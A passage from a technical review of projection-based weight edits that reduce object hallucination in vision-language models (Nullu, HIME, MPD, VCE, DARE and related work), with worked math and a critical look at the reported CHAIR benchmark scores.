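Uppaal and colleagues also argue that ProFS resembles a cleaner version of the first step of direct preference optimization (DPO), and Yang and colleagues extend the argument to Nullu. DPO is a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

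L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The number β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical. Both logarithms are zero, and each pair gets a weight of σ(0) = ½. The first change to the weights is then proportional to

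∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity fastest.

To compare this with a projection, Uppaal and colleagues replace the transformer with a one-layer logistic model. A feature vector x passes through a single matrix W, and the probability of word y is

π(y|x) = exp(o_yᵀWx) ÷ Z

The vector o_y belongs to word y in the output vocabulary, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If Z is left out, the gradient of log π(y|x) is o_y xᵀ. With t for the truthful answer and h for the hallucinated one, the first DPO step is proportional to

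o_t x_tᵀ − o_h x_hᵀ

Adding and subtracting o_h x_tᵀ splits it in two:

−[o_h (x_h − x_t)ᵀ + (o_h − o_t) x_tᵀ]

The feature-difference term, o_h(x_h − x_t)ᵀ, lowers the score of the hallucinated word for inputs that lean towards the hallucinated features. Nullu resembles DPO because the vector x_h − x_t corresponds to a row of Nullu's difference matrix. DPO averages such terms over the pairs, while the SVD extracts their main directions, which is what Uppaal and colleagues mean by calling the projection denoised.

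The output-difference term, (o_h − o_t)x_tᵀ, makes the model favour the truthful word over the hallucinated one when given truthful features. The projection has no such term, because Nullu computes V from hidden states alone and doesn't use information about which word should have come next.

The treatment of Z weakens the link further. Both derivations cancel Z between the two answers and then simplify to one-word answers. But two one-word answers to the same prompt have the same input, so x_h − x_t is zero and the whole DPO step comes from the output-difference term. For example, the feature vector after "pasta on a" is the same whether the next word is "plate" or "fork". In longer answers the earlier words can differ, which makes x_h − x_t non-zero, but Z then differs too and no longer cancels. The correct gradient replaces each o_y with o_y minus the model's average output vector for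 that input. It still contains a feature-difference term, but multiplied by a different vector.

The DPO step and Nullu's projection also act on different sides of W. In the DPO step, x_h − x_t multiplies from the right, where W receives its input, while Nullu's formula puts VVᵀ on the left, where W produces its output. The projection also removes a fixed part of W, whereas the size of a DPO step depends on a learning rate.

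### Which answer is preferred?

In Rafailov and colleagues' loss, the preferred answer comes first. Yang and colleagues put y⁺ first but define it as the hallucinated response and y⁻ as the truthful one, so training on the loss as printed would make hallucinated answers more likely. Uppaal and colleagues make the same swap in their appendix, putting toxic text in the preferred position, so Yang and colleagues probably copied the mistake along with the derivation.

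Swapping every label in the dataset reverses the DPO step but leaves Nullu's edit unchanged, because the SVD doesn't depend on signs. This helps protect against labelling errors. When Uppaal and colleagues flipped half the labels, GPT-2's toxicity after ProFS was 28.2%, close to the 26.8% with correct labels. After DPO it was 51.4%, worse than the unedited model's 48.0%.

The same property makes the projection very different from preference training, because the projection favors neither answer, while DPO uses the labels to decide which one to encourage.

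The comparison has some empirical support. Uppaal and colleagues computed real first-step DPO gradients for the feed-forward matrices and found that the toxic subspace accounted for much more of these gradients than of random matrices. The overlap was stronger in later layers and grew with the number of pairs. This makes a shared target plausible for toxic text. But they projected the gradients from the left, the side of the output vectors in the logistic model, so the overlap may come from the vectors for toxic words rather than from the feature differences the derivation relies on.

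Although Nullu's projection resembles DPO's first training step, the resulting models may differ. After that step, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. Nullu applies its projection once and has no equivalent correction. The similarity is a reason to try the edit, but it doesn't show that Nullu will affect hallucination or general ability as DPO does.

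### What remains in the residual stream

The factor model describes a whole hidden state, but the edit changes only what a feed-forward block adds to it. Suppose the hidden state entering the block is (5, 0), which has a component of 3 along v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows two possible outputs of the block, assuming the projection acts on that output.

| Block's output | Sum without edit | Component along v | Sum with edit | Component along v |
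|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (6, 2) | 5.2 | (4.68, 0.24) | 3 |
| (−1, −2) | (4, −2) | 0.8 | (5.32, −0.24) | 3 |

In both cases the 3 already in the stream remains. With (−1, −2), the unedited block would have reduced the 3 to 0.8, and the edit prevents this. If some blocks in a real model correct a drift towards hallucination, the projection disables that correction too.

Later layers can also restore a direction that an earlier layer no longer writes. For example, the edit to the feed-forward block in layer 18 removes only the directions measured at that layer, which may not include those removed in layer 17. Nullu therefore limits one source of the hallucinated component in the upper half of the model, and we can't tell from the factor model how much of the component comes from that source.

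### A different null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use "null space" in another sense in *AlphaEdit*, a model-editing method for changing some facts in a language model while preserving others. They treat the second feed-forward matrix W as a store that maps keys to values. A key is the vector that enters W when the model processes, for example, "The latest Olympic Game was held in", and the value is the output that leads to the answer.

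AlphaEdit collects the keys of facts to preserve as the columns of a matrix K₀. It then builds a projection P onto the directions that those keys don't use, and applies P to the proposed change Δ:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The last step holds because PK₀ = 0. The new matrix gives the same output as the old one for every preserved key.

A two-dimensional case shows this. Let the preserved key be (1, 0) and the proposed change be

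Δ = [2 1; 0 3]

P keeps only the second coordinate, so

ΔP = [0 1; 0 3]

Multiplying (1, 0) by ΔP gives (0, 0), so the output for the preserved key stays the same. Multiplying (0, 1) by ΔP gives (1, 3), so the edit can still change the output for other keys.

Nullu projects the output of W onto the null space of the hallucinated directions, while AlphaEdit restricts the change to W so that chosen inputs keep their outputs. Nullu changes W by −VVᵀW, which alters the output for a truthful input whenever that output has a component along V. This is why the truthful feature (5, 0) became (3.2, −2.4). Unlike AlphaEdit, Nullu doesn't guarantee that chosen outputs stay the same, because its equations don't include a set of outputs to preserve.

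Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't cover facts outside that sample. Real data rarely leaves any direction completely unused, so they treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The edit therefore preserves outputs only approximately, even for the sampled facts.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) largely confirmed the published results for the original models. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, 99% of the edits had succeeded, but the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan note that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample of knowledge, so the original proof doesn't establish what happens as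 edits accumulate.

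## Later edits that grade, restrict or rebuild the projection

Nullu removes its directions completely from every layer it edits, regardless of how much that layer contributes to hallucination, and nothing in its equations protects true content. *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. LLaVA-1.5 described a picture of a bed and added a chair and a couch that weren't there. After Nullu's edit, the description left out the chair but also the bed. One picture can't show how often this happens, but several methods from 2026 were designed to address the same concern. Some weaken the edit in certain layers or apply it to fewer weights, while others look for better directions to remove.

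### Scoring each layer

HIME, short for Hallucination Insensitivity Model Editing, uses the same LURE pairs as Nullu. It scores each layer and uses that score to set the strength of the edit.

The model reads an image with its true caption and then with its false one. At each layer, every token divides its attention among itself and the earlier tokens. For an input of J tokens, the resulting weights form a J × J table, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. Akl and colleagues average the tables of all the attention heads and sort the J² numbers into a histogram, which records what share of them falls into each range of sizes. If p_b is the share in range b for the true caption and q_b the share for the false one, the layer's Hallucination Insensitivity Score is

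HIS = Σ p_b × log(p_b ÷ q_b)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two histograms are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two ranges, small and large weights, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 for the true caption and 0.6 and 0.4 for the false one. The score is then

0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.091

Akl and colleagues take a high score to mean that the layer separates true captions from false ones and needs little editing, and a low score to mean that it separates them poorly and needs more. The opposite reading is also possible, since a layer's attention might change a lot because that layer is processing the invented object. HIME removes the directions along which the hidden states differ most, but it makes the smallest edits in the layers where attention differs most. Both choices could be right,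 because attention and hidden states are different things. Editing one layer at a time would test whether low-scoring layers contribute more to hallucination.

The histogram also discards the positions of the attention weights. If a layer shifts its attention from the image to the preceding words but the weights keep the same sizes, the score is zero, even though one would expect a language prior to cause this kind of shift. A longer false caption can raise the score just by spreading attention over more tokens, which makes individual weights smaller.

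### Removing part of a direction

HIME converts each layer's score into a number c between 0 and 1, which is high where the score is low. The edit is

W_ed = (I − cVVᵀ)W

With c = 0 the weights stay as they were, and with c = 1 this is Nullu's full projection. Take c = 0.5, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and the layer output (1, 2) from the earlier example. The output's component along v is 2.2, and the edit removes half of it:

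(1, 2) − 0.5 × (1.32, 1.76) = (0.34, 1.12)

The new component is 0.34 × 0.6 + 1.12 × 0.8 = 1.1. The truthful feature (5, 0) becomes (4.1, −1.2), whereas the full projection turned it into (3.2, −2.4). It loses 18% of its strength along its original direction instead of 36%.

Grading halves both the damage to true content and the removal of hallucinated content, so it separates the two no better than Nullu does. It can help only by putting the strong edits in layers where the removed directions carry mostly hallucination, so the method depends on the score being right.

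Applying a graded edit twice by mistake also removes more than intended. With c = 0.5, the second edit leaves a quarter of the original component instead of half, whereas repeating a full projection with the same V changes nothing.

HIME's algorithm edits two matrices in each feed-forward block, multiplying W_up on the left and W_down on the right. The matrix shapes match if vectors are rows, in which case the edit weakens both the block's input and its output along V. In LLaVA-1.5, the running vector also enters each block through a gate matrix, which the algorithm doesn't list, so the edit to the input would be incomplete.

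### Which tokens count

Nullu gets one vector per caption by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens equally. Akl and colleagues want to give more weight to tokens that matter more in attention, but their text calculates the weights by averaging each row of the attention table, while their algorithm averages each column. A made-up table for three tokens shows the difference.

| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 | Row average |
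|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Column average | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.17 | |

Each row of attention weights sums to one, so the average of a row with J entries is always 1/J. The text's version therefore gives every token the same weight, which makes it the same as Nullu's plain average, and attention has no effect on the result.

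The column averages do differ, since they measure how much attention each token receives, but they are biased towards early tokens. Every later token can attend to the first one, while the last token can receive attention only from itself, so its weight cannot exceed 1/J. Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinated objects cluster towards the end of a description, so the algorithm's version tends to underweight the words of most interest.

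### Two descriptions of the layer profile

Akl and colleagues plotted the score for several VLMs and found similar curves in all of them, but their figure captions contradict each other. A caption in the main text describes the middle layers as the most robust and the early and late layers as sensitive to hallucination. A caption in the supplement describes the middle layers as the most susceptible and the others as comparatively robust. One figure may show the score and the other its complement, but readers can't tell from the captions which layers receive the strongest edit.

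In LLaVA-1.5 with five directions removed, editing layers 20–32 brought CHAIR_S down to 13.8%. CHAIR_S was 18.2% when the edit was extended to start at layer 10, and 18.6% when it started at layer 5. This suggests that the middle layers are better left unedited, as the main text's caption implies.

This result also counts against the score. Including layers 10 to 19 lost most of the improvement over the unedited model, which scored 19.5% with beam search. If those layers are robust, c should be close to zero there, and including them should make little difference. Akl and colleagues point out that the score needs no tuning, but they still choose the layers and the rank for each model, and for mPLUG-Owl2 they edit every layer.

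They also ran HIME on LLaVA-1.5 without the score and report markedly better results with it. But the score both weakens the edit overall and varies its strength across layers, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Using the same intermediate c in every layer, or shuffling the scores among the layers, would show whether the score adds anything beyond a gentler edit.

### Protecting true content and editing fewer weights

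Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* that earlier edits cause a loss of ability because they remove directions that contain ordinary meaning along with hallucination, and because they change every weight in the chosen matrices. Editing one feed-forward matrix in each of 16 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B changes about 720 million weights, since each matrix has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. Their method, MPD, tries to fix both problems.

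MPD applies SVD to the hidden states of the true captions and keeps the 2,500 strongest directions, which Zhu and colleagues call the faithful subspace. It then removes everything in that subspace from the states of the false captions and treats the residual as hallucination, rather than subtracting the true caption's state from the false one's. ProFS's centring step has the same purpose but protects only one direction.

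The printed formula for this step doesn't match the text. It uses the left singular vectors, which combine captions, instead of the right singular vectors, which combine features. Suppose two true captions both have the state (1, 0) and two false captions both have (1, 2), so the hallucinated part is (0, 2). The version in the text removes the first coordinate and correctly leaves (0, 2). The printed formula subtracts the average of the two false states from each of them, which leaves (0, 0) and loses the hallucinated part. The formula is probably a misprint, because the accompanying proof is about directions in feature space.

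According to that proof, the residual estimates hallucination more accurately than Nullu's subtraction, but accuracy there means closeness to only the part of the hallucination that lies outside the faithful subspace. Suppose the hallucinated part is (3, 4) and true captions use the direction (1, 0). The target is then (0, 4). Without noise, subtraction recovers all of (3, 4), and the extra 3 counts as an error. Measured against the whole hallucinated part, subtraction is more accurate than the residual whenever enough of that part lies inside the faithful subspace.

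Thousands of true captions of everyday photographs mention forks, chairs and people, so the 2,500 directions that MPD protects probably include the ones for these objects. This helps preserve correct mentions of real forks, but it leaves MPD to target only what distinguishes an invented fork from a real one, if the model represents that difference at all.

MPD then selects which weights to edit. A feed-forward matrix in LLaVA-1.5-7B consists of 11,008 vectors, one per neuron, each containing 4,096 numbers. (Zhu and colleagues don't say which of the matrices they edit.) MPD calculates the cosine similarity between each vector and the residual of every false caption, averages the results for each vector, and edits only the K vectors with the highest averages. A vector that points directly away from the residuals gets the lowest average and stays unchanged, whereas Nullu's projection treats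 opposite directions alike.

Zhu and colleagues' main setting is K = 6,000, more than half of the 11,008 vectors, although they describe the edited weights as a small subset. Editing only the top 1,000 vectors lowered CHAIR_S from 20.4% to 14.5%, compared with 13.1% for K = 5,000. The top 9% of the vectors thus gave about four fifths of the reduction achieved with K = 5,000. Editing 1,000 vectors chosen at random would show whether the ranking is responsible for this.

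Finally, MPD projects the selected vectors:

w ← (I − X̃ᵀ(X̃X̃ᵀ)⁻¹X̃)w

The rows of X̃ are the residuals. The formula has no rank k to limit the edit, so it removes every direction they span. After MPD sets aside 2,500 of the 4,096 dimensions, the residuals lie in the other 1,596, and a few thousand captions would normally be enough to span them. The edit would then remove 1,596 directions from each edited vector, while Nullu removes four from LLaVA-1.5. With that many captions, X̃X̃ᵀ also has no ordinary inverse, so the code would need a substitute such as the pseudoinverse.

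If the residuals fill all the remaining dimensions, the projection no longer depends on the false captions. It keeps the 2,500 directions that true captions use most and deletes the others, and the false captions affect only which vectors it edits. The edit may be milder than one would expect from the number of deleted directions, because the true captions' states are weakest along them. But MPD would then work mainly by restricting more than half of the neurons to directions common in true captions, rather than by removing directions specific to hallucination.

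### Altering the image instead of the caption

Nullu, HIME and MPD all compare true captions with false ones, which can also differ in length and wording. *VCE* (visual contrastive editing; Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the text fixed and changing the image. The model receives the same prompt, such as "describe the image in detail", once with a clean image and once with a noisy copy. The noise is meant to obscure the image so that the model relies more on its language prior. Some decoding methods use a distorted image in the same way, but they need it for every answer, while VCE needs it only to calculate the edit.

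VCE makes the noisy copy by adding random noise in many small steps, each of which also fades the image slightly. The result is

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps grows. At a = 0.25, for example, the copy contains half of the original signal and 0.87 units of noise.

For each token, VCE measures the shift Δ in its logit, the model's raw score for that token before conversion to a probability. It divides Δ by a robust estimate of the spread of the shifts to get a number z, which determines the token's weight w. Tokens with z up to 1.5 get the minimum weight of 0.05, and those with z of 3.5 or more get a weight of 1. In between, the weight is

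w = 0.05 + 0.95 × ((z − 1.5) ÷ 2)²

so a token with z = 2.5 gets about 0.29. The difference between the noisy and clean hidden states, averaged over the tokens with these weights, becomes one row of the difference matrix. SVD and projection then follow as in Nullu.

Huang and colleagues call this z-scoring, but their formula omits the usual step of subtracting the median before dividing. If the shifts are large compared with their spread, the printed formula hardly distinguishes between tokens. For example, if five tokens have shifts of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the estimated spread is about 0.15, so z runs from 6.7 to 9.4 and every token gets the full weight. With the median subtracted, no z would exceed 1.4 and every token would get the minimum weight.

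VCE needs no labels, so nothing in the calculation indicates whether a hallucination occurred. The hidden states come from the prompt, before the model has written anything, and the prompt names no objects. Comparing them for clear and noisy images shows how they change when the picture becomes hard to see. Some of that change may come from a stronger language prior, but some must come from the loss of visual information. Because the projection does not depend on the sign of the change, it could suppress what a clear image contributes as well as what a noisy one brings out. Huang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations and higher BLEU scores in all three models they tested, so any suppression of useful visual information can't have been severe, though neither result rules it out.

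The method edits layers 16–32 of LLaVA-1.5 to remove four directions, using the formula W(I − SSᵀ), where S holds the directions. The paper doesn't specify which matrix W is. As with Nullu, the equation alone isn't enough to tell whether the edit acts on the matrix's input or its output.

CIPHER, introduced in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026), also uses altered images, but it changes the model's hidden states rather than its weights. GPT-3.5 adds plausible false objects to the captions of 5,000 COCO images. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then adds noise to each image up to the halfway point of its usual schedule and removes it again, guided by the false caption. This produces five altered versions of each image that largely keep its layout but contain new objects, such as a bunch of grapes. The vision-language model reads the true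 caption with the original and altered images, and SVD finds the main directions in which its hidden states differ. CIPHER projects these directions out of the hidden states at every generation step. Unlike Nullu's edit, this also removes any component along those directions that is already in the running vector.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The false captions in LURE are also not the VLM's own mistakes. Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, found that editing with directions from such captions hardly changed the gap between the model's scores for the true and hallucinated words. The hallucinated word often still scored higher, so the model chose it. Their method adds two further sets of directions.

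One set comes from captions the model writes itself. DARE uses CHAIR's procedure to find the first hallucinated object in a caption, then records how the hidden state changed over the last three steps up to that word. If the caption contains "next to a fork" and the image has no fork, these are the changes from "next" to "to", from "to" to "a", and from "a" to "fork". SVD then finds the main directions among the changes from all such captions.

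These are the model's real errors, but the calculation has no baseline to compare them with, such as the steps that lead to correctly named objects. The hidden state also changes before the model names a fork that is in the image, and DARE doesn't subtract those changes. The directions may therefore reflect changes that precede any noun, in which case removing them could lower CHAIR by making the model name fewer objects.

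The other set comes from BEAF, which pairs COCO images with copies from which an object has been erased. The model reads the same text with both images, so a caption that mentions the object is true only of the original. This isolates a single object much better than adding noise to the whole picture. But it shares VCE's problem, because the difference between the two states includes the visual evidence for an object that was in the original.

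Lee and colleagues merge the directions from the model's own captions with Nullu's, after removing any overlap, and project them out of W_down's output. They project the image-based directions out of the attention layer's output matrix, which Nullu doesn't edit. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 14.9% with all three sets of directions and 15.6% without Nullu's. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it isn't clear that Nullu's directions add anything to the other two sets.

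### How many directions, and in which layers

Three of these methods were tested at different ranks on LLaVA-1.5. The table gives CHAIR_S, with the number of directions removed in brackets. In the DARE row, only the number of directions from the model's own captions varies.

| Method | Lowest rank | Best rank | Next rank | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIME | 20.2% (2) | 13.8% (5) | 17.0% (10) | 15.8% (32) |
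| VCE | 20.0% (2) | 15.4% (4) | 17.6% (8) | 17.4% (16) |
| DARE | 18.4% (1) | 15.1% (2) | 17.4% (4) | 17.1% (8) |

Removing the first two directions brought no improvement in HIME or VCE, though it should bring much of the benefit if the leading directions trigger hallucination, as Yang and colleagues suppose. The unedited model scored 19.5% in Akl and colleagues' tests and 19.3% in Huang and colleagues'. Scores improved only when the edit also removed the next two or three directions, and removing still more reversed part of the improvement.

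The leading directions may reflect something other than hallucination, such as caption length or image noise. Chance probably explains some of the variation in the results too. With 500 captions and a true rate of 15%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of four settings will tend to look better than it is. A drop from 20% to 14% or 15% is harder to explain by chance alone.

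The layer tests don't agree either. With MPD, editing only layers 30–32 barely changed CHAIR_S (20.1%, against 20.4% for the unedited model), but HIME reached 15.6% by editing the same layers. For directions taken from the model's own captions, Lee and colleagues got the best result by editing the upper half of LLaVA-1.5, which lowered CHAIR_S from 24.3% to 15.1%. Editing only the first eight layers, which Nullu does not edit, lowered it to 17.4%, about three quarters of that reduction.

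## How far hallucination falls on new images

Most of the evidence that these edits reduce hallucination in captions comes from one test, which Yang and colleagues ran for Nullu and later papers adopted. They drew 500 photographs at random from COCO's validation set, prompted each model with "Please describe this image in detail", stopped every caption at 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), and scored the captions with CHAIR. They averaged the scores from three runs with different random seeds. Because they generated captions without random sampling, a new seed shouldn't change the caption for a given photograph, so the three runs probably differ in which photographs they used.

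### Nullu's effect in captions

The table gives CHAIR_S, with CHAIR_I in brackets.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Nullu |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% (7.1%) | 19.5% (6.8%) | 15.2% (5.3%) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% (12.2%) | 30.1% (11.9%) | 21.4% (9.0%) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% (8.6%) | 20.3% (7.6%) | 15.6% (5.8%) |

Compared with greedy decoding, Nullu lowered CHAIR_S by about a quarter on LLaVA-1.5 and by about a third on MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. But Yang and colleagues ran the edited LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with three beams, and beam search reduces hallucination even without an edit, so the unedited models' beam-search scores are the fairer baseline for these two. They ran the edited mPLUG-Owl2 with a single beam, which is the same as greedy decoding, so the greedy score is the right baseline for that model. Against these baselines, Nullu lowered CHAIR_S by 22% on LLaVA-1.5,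 29% on MiniGPT-4 and 32% on mPLUG-Owl2.

Of 500 captions that LLaVA-1.5 writes with beam search, about 98 contain an invented object. Editing the model lowers this to 76. The number falls from about 150 to 107 for MiniGPT-4 and from about 115 to 78 for mPLUG-Owl2. The edited models therefore still write between two thirds and four fifths as many of these captions as the originals. These are net figures, so an edit that cleared 30 captions but added invented objects to 8 others would get the same CHAIR_S as one that only cleared 22.

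Some of the difference could be chance. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell by 4.3 percentage points, from 19.5% to 15.2%. If those rates came from two separate sets of 500 captions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so the fall is less than twice the standard error. The improvements on MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 are about three times their standard errors. Averaging three runs makes all of these results more reliable, and so does using the same photographs before and after the edit, if Yang and colleagues did so. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall on all three models.

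The size of the fall is less certain. With beam search, unedited LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.5 ± 2.3 and the edited model scored 15.2 ± 0.6. If these margins are standard deviations over the three runs, and both versions were tested on the same photographs in each run, the improvement had a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points, so it was noticeably larger on some sets of photographs than on others.

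Yang and colleagues also seem to have chosen Nullu's settings with the same test. They scored several ranks and layer ranges on LLaVA-1.5 with CHAIR, and the best combination has exactly the scores they report as the main result, 15.2% and 5.30%. That combination removes four directions. Removing two gave a CHAIR_S of 20.2%, no better than without an edit. Removing eight gave 17.8%, only 1.7 points better than beam search, and removing sixteen gave 17.2%. Choosing the rank on one set of photographs and reporting the score on another would remove the advantage of picking the best score.

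Of the six other remedies compared, the decoding method HALC came closest to Nullu. With HALC, 16.9% of captions from LLaVA-1.5 contained a hallucinated object, as did 25.2% from MiniGPT-4 and 18.8% from mPLUG-Owl2. For LLaVA-1.5, that is eight or nine more such captions in 500 than with Nullu.

### Longer descriptions

A 64-token limit probably leaves some hallucinations uncounted, because invented objects cluster towards the end of a description. Even LLaVA's "brief" descriptions averaged 91 words in Li and colleagues' test.

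Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5 with several token limits. Longer captions named more objects and contained more hallucinations, but at each length the model edited with Nullu still hallucinated less than the unedited one. They show this result in a graph, without a table of scores.

The OPOPE test allowed longer descriptions, of up to 256 tokens, and checked them for a fixed set of present and absent objects. With beam search, 7.5% of the listed objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were absent from the image before the edit and 6.5% after it, a relative fall of 13%, compared with 22% for CHAIR_S at 64 tokens. The corresponding falls in OPOPE were 24% for MiniGPT-4 and 36% for mPLUG-Owl2. OPOPE checks only six objects per image, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the result for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the edit may help less in longer descriptions.

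### The edits of 2026

The scores reported for the later edits are mostly lower than Nullu's in the 64-token test. The table again gives CHAIR_S, with CHAIR_I in brackets. For the three older models, the scores without editing are for greedy decoding.

| Model | Unedited | Nullu | HIME | MPD | VCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% (7.1%) | 15.2% (5.3%) | 13.8% (4.6%) | 12.8% (4.2%) | 15.4% (5.2%) |
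| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% (12.2%) | 21.4% (9.0%) | 16.8% (7.4%) | 19.4% (7.5%) | 21.7% (8.8%) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% (8.6%) | 15.6% (5.8%) | 15.4% (5.2%) | 14.0% (5.0%) | 15.3% (5.8%) |
| Qwen2-VL-8B | 20.8% (5.4%) | – | 17.2% (4.4%) | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% (4.6%) | – | 6.0% (3.4%) | – | – |

HIME, which varies the strength of the edit by layer, has the lowest CHAIR_S on MiniGPT-4. MPD, which edits only selected weight vectors, has the lowest on LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2. Many of the gaps are small. One percentage point is five captions in 500, and HIME and Nullu differ by one caption on mPLUG-Owl2.

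The beam-search baseline is also the right comparison for MPD, because Zhu and colleagues used three beams for every model. Against that baseline, MPD's reductions are 34% on LLaVA-1.5, 36% on MiniGPT-4 and 31% on mPLUG-Owl2, instead of 37%, 40% and 39%. In a separate test of how many weight vectors to edit, the same setting of 6,000 vectors gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR_S of 13.3% instead of 12.8%, a difference as large as some of those between methods.

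DARE's 14.9% on LLaVA-1.5 isn't directly comparable with these scores, because Lee and colleagues started from 24.3% for the unedited model, not 20.4%.

### HIME's average of 61.8%

Akl and colleagues say in their abstract that HIME reduces hallucination by an average of 61.8% "across open-ended generation benchmarks", including CHAIR, MME and ratings by GPT-4V. They give the same figure in their list of contributions, but for CHAIR alone and for the three older models.

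The scores Akl and colleagues report don't support a 61.8% cut. CHAIR_S fell by 32% on LLaVA-1.5, 48% on MiniGPT-4 and 33% on mPLUG-Owl2, while CHAIR_I fell by 36%, 39% and 40%. Both average 38%. The baseline here is greedy decoding, which favours HIME because they ran the edited LLaVA-1.5 with three beams and the edited MiniGPT-4 with two. HIME brought CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 down to 13.8%, whereas a 61.8% cut would have brought it to 7.8%.

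Dividing each fall in CHAIR_I by the score after the edit, instead of the score before it, gives 55%, 64% and 66%. The average is about 61.9%, very close to the published figure. If Akl and colleagues did this, their figure means that the unedited models' rate of invented objects is about 62% higher than the edited models' rate. That is the same as a cut of about 38%, since 1 − 1 ÷ 1.62 is about 0.38.

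### Newer models

The Qwen results are the only ones in the table for models released after 2023. HIME lowered CHAIR_S by 17% on Qwen2-VL, from 104 to 86 affected captions in 500, and by 29% on Qwen3-VL, from 42 to 30. If the edited and unedited captions are treated as independent samples, each improvement is only about one and a half times its standard error. Akl and colleagues used two beams for the edited Qwen models and don't state how many they used for the unedited ones, so beam search could account for some of the difference.

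Unedited Qwen3-VL scored 8.4%, lower than any edited version of the older models, so switching to a newer model may reduce invented objects more than editing an old one. But Qwen3-VL may score lower partly because it names fewer objects within the 64-token limit and so has fewer chances to invent one. If each affected caption contains one invented object, dividing CHAIR_S by CHAIR_I gives the average number of COCO objects per caption, which is about 3.9 for Qwen2-VL (20.8 ÷ 5.36) and 1.8 for Qwen3-VL (8.4 ÷ 4.62).

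### Scores that later papers copied

Nullu's score of 15.2% on LLaVA-1.5 appears in three papers, but it almost certainly comes from one measurement. Akl and colleagues report exactly the same scores and margins of error as Yang and colleagues for both greedy decoding and Nullu. Zhu and colleagues report the same averages, with slightly different margins for Nullu. New tests on random photographs wouldn't match so exactly. The agreement therefore doesn't show that anyone has replicated Nullu's result, and comparing later edits with Nullu means assuming they were tested on equally difficult photographs.

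All nine margins that Zhu and colleagues report for MPD, which cover CHAIR_S, CHAIR_I and BLEU on three models, are identical to those that Yang and colleagues reported for Nullu. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, both papers have ±0.60, ±0.03 and ±0.04. The MPD margins are probably left over from a copied row. If so, they don't indicate how much MPD's own scores varied.

The results for VCE, which finds its directions with noisy images, are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report CHAIR_S scores of 19.3% for LLaVA-1.5, 30.4% for MiniGPT-4 and 20.1% for mPLUG-Owl2 before editing. They label these scores as greedy decoding, but each is within 0.3 points of the score Yang and colleagues report for beam search. Relative to the unedited models, VCE lowered CHAIR_S by 20%, 29% and 24%.

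For the four rival methods that they compare with VCE, Huang and colleagues' CHAIR_S scores are all within 0.4 points of those in *Nullu*. The scores for VCE are just as close to Nullu's own, and this continues through the tests of different layers and ranks on LLaVA-1.5:

| Setting | Nullu | VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 16–32, rank 4 | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Layers 24–32 | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Layers 28–32 | 18.2% | 18.5% |
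| Layers 31–32 | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Rank 2 | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Rank 8 | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Rank 16 | 17.2% | 17.4% |

Scores from independently chosen photographs would typically differ by a point or more. Shared photographs and evaluation code could explain why the rival methods' scores match, but not why VCE's scores follow Nullu's at every setting, unless noisy images and false captions lead to nearly the same directions. Huang and colleagues don't compare the two subspaces or comment on the similarity. Until someone runs both methods side by side, VCE's scores are weak evidence that a second way of finding the subspace works.

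### What counts as a new image

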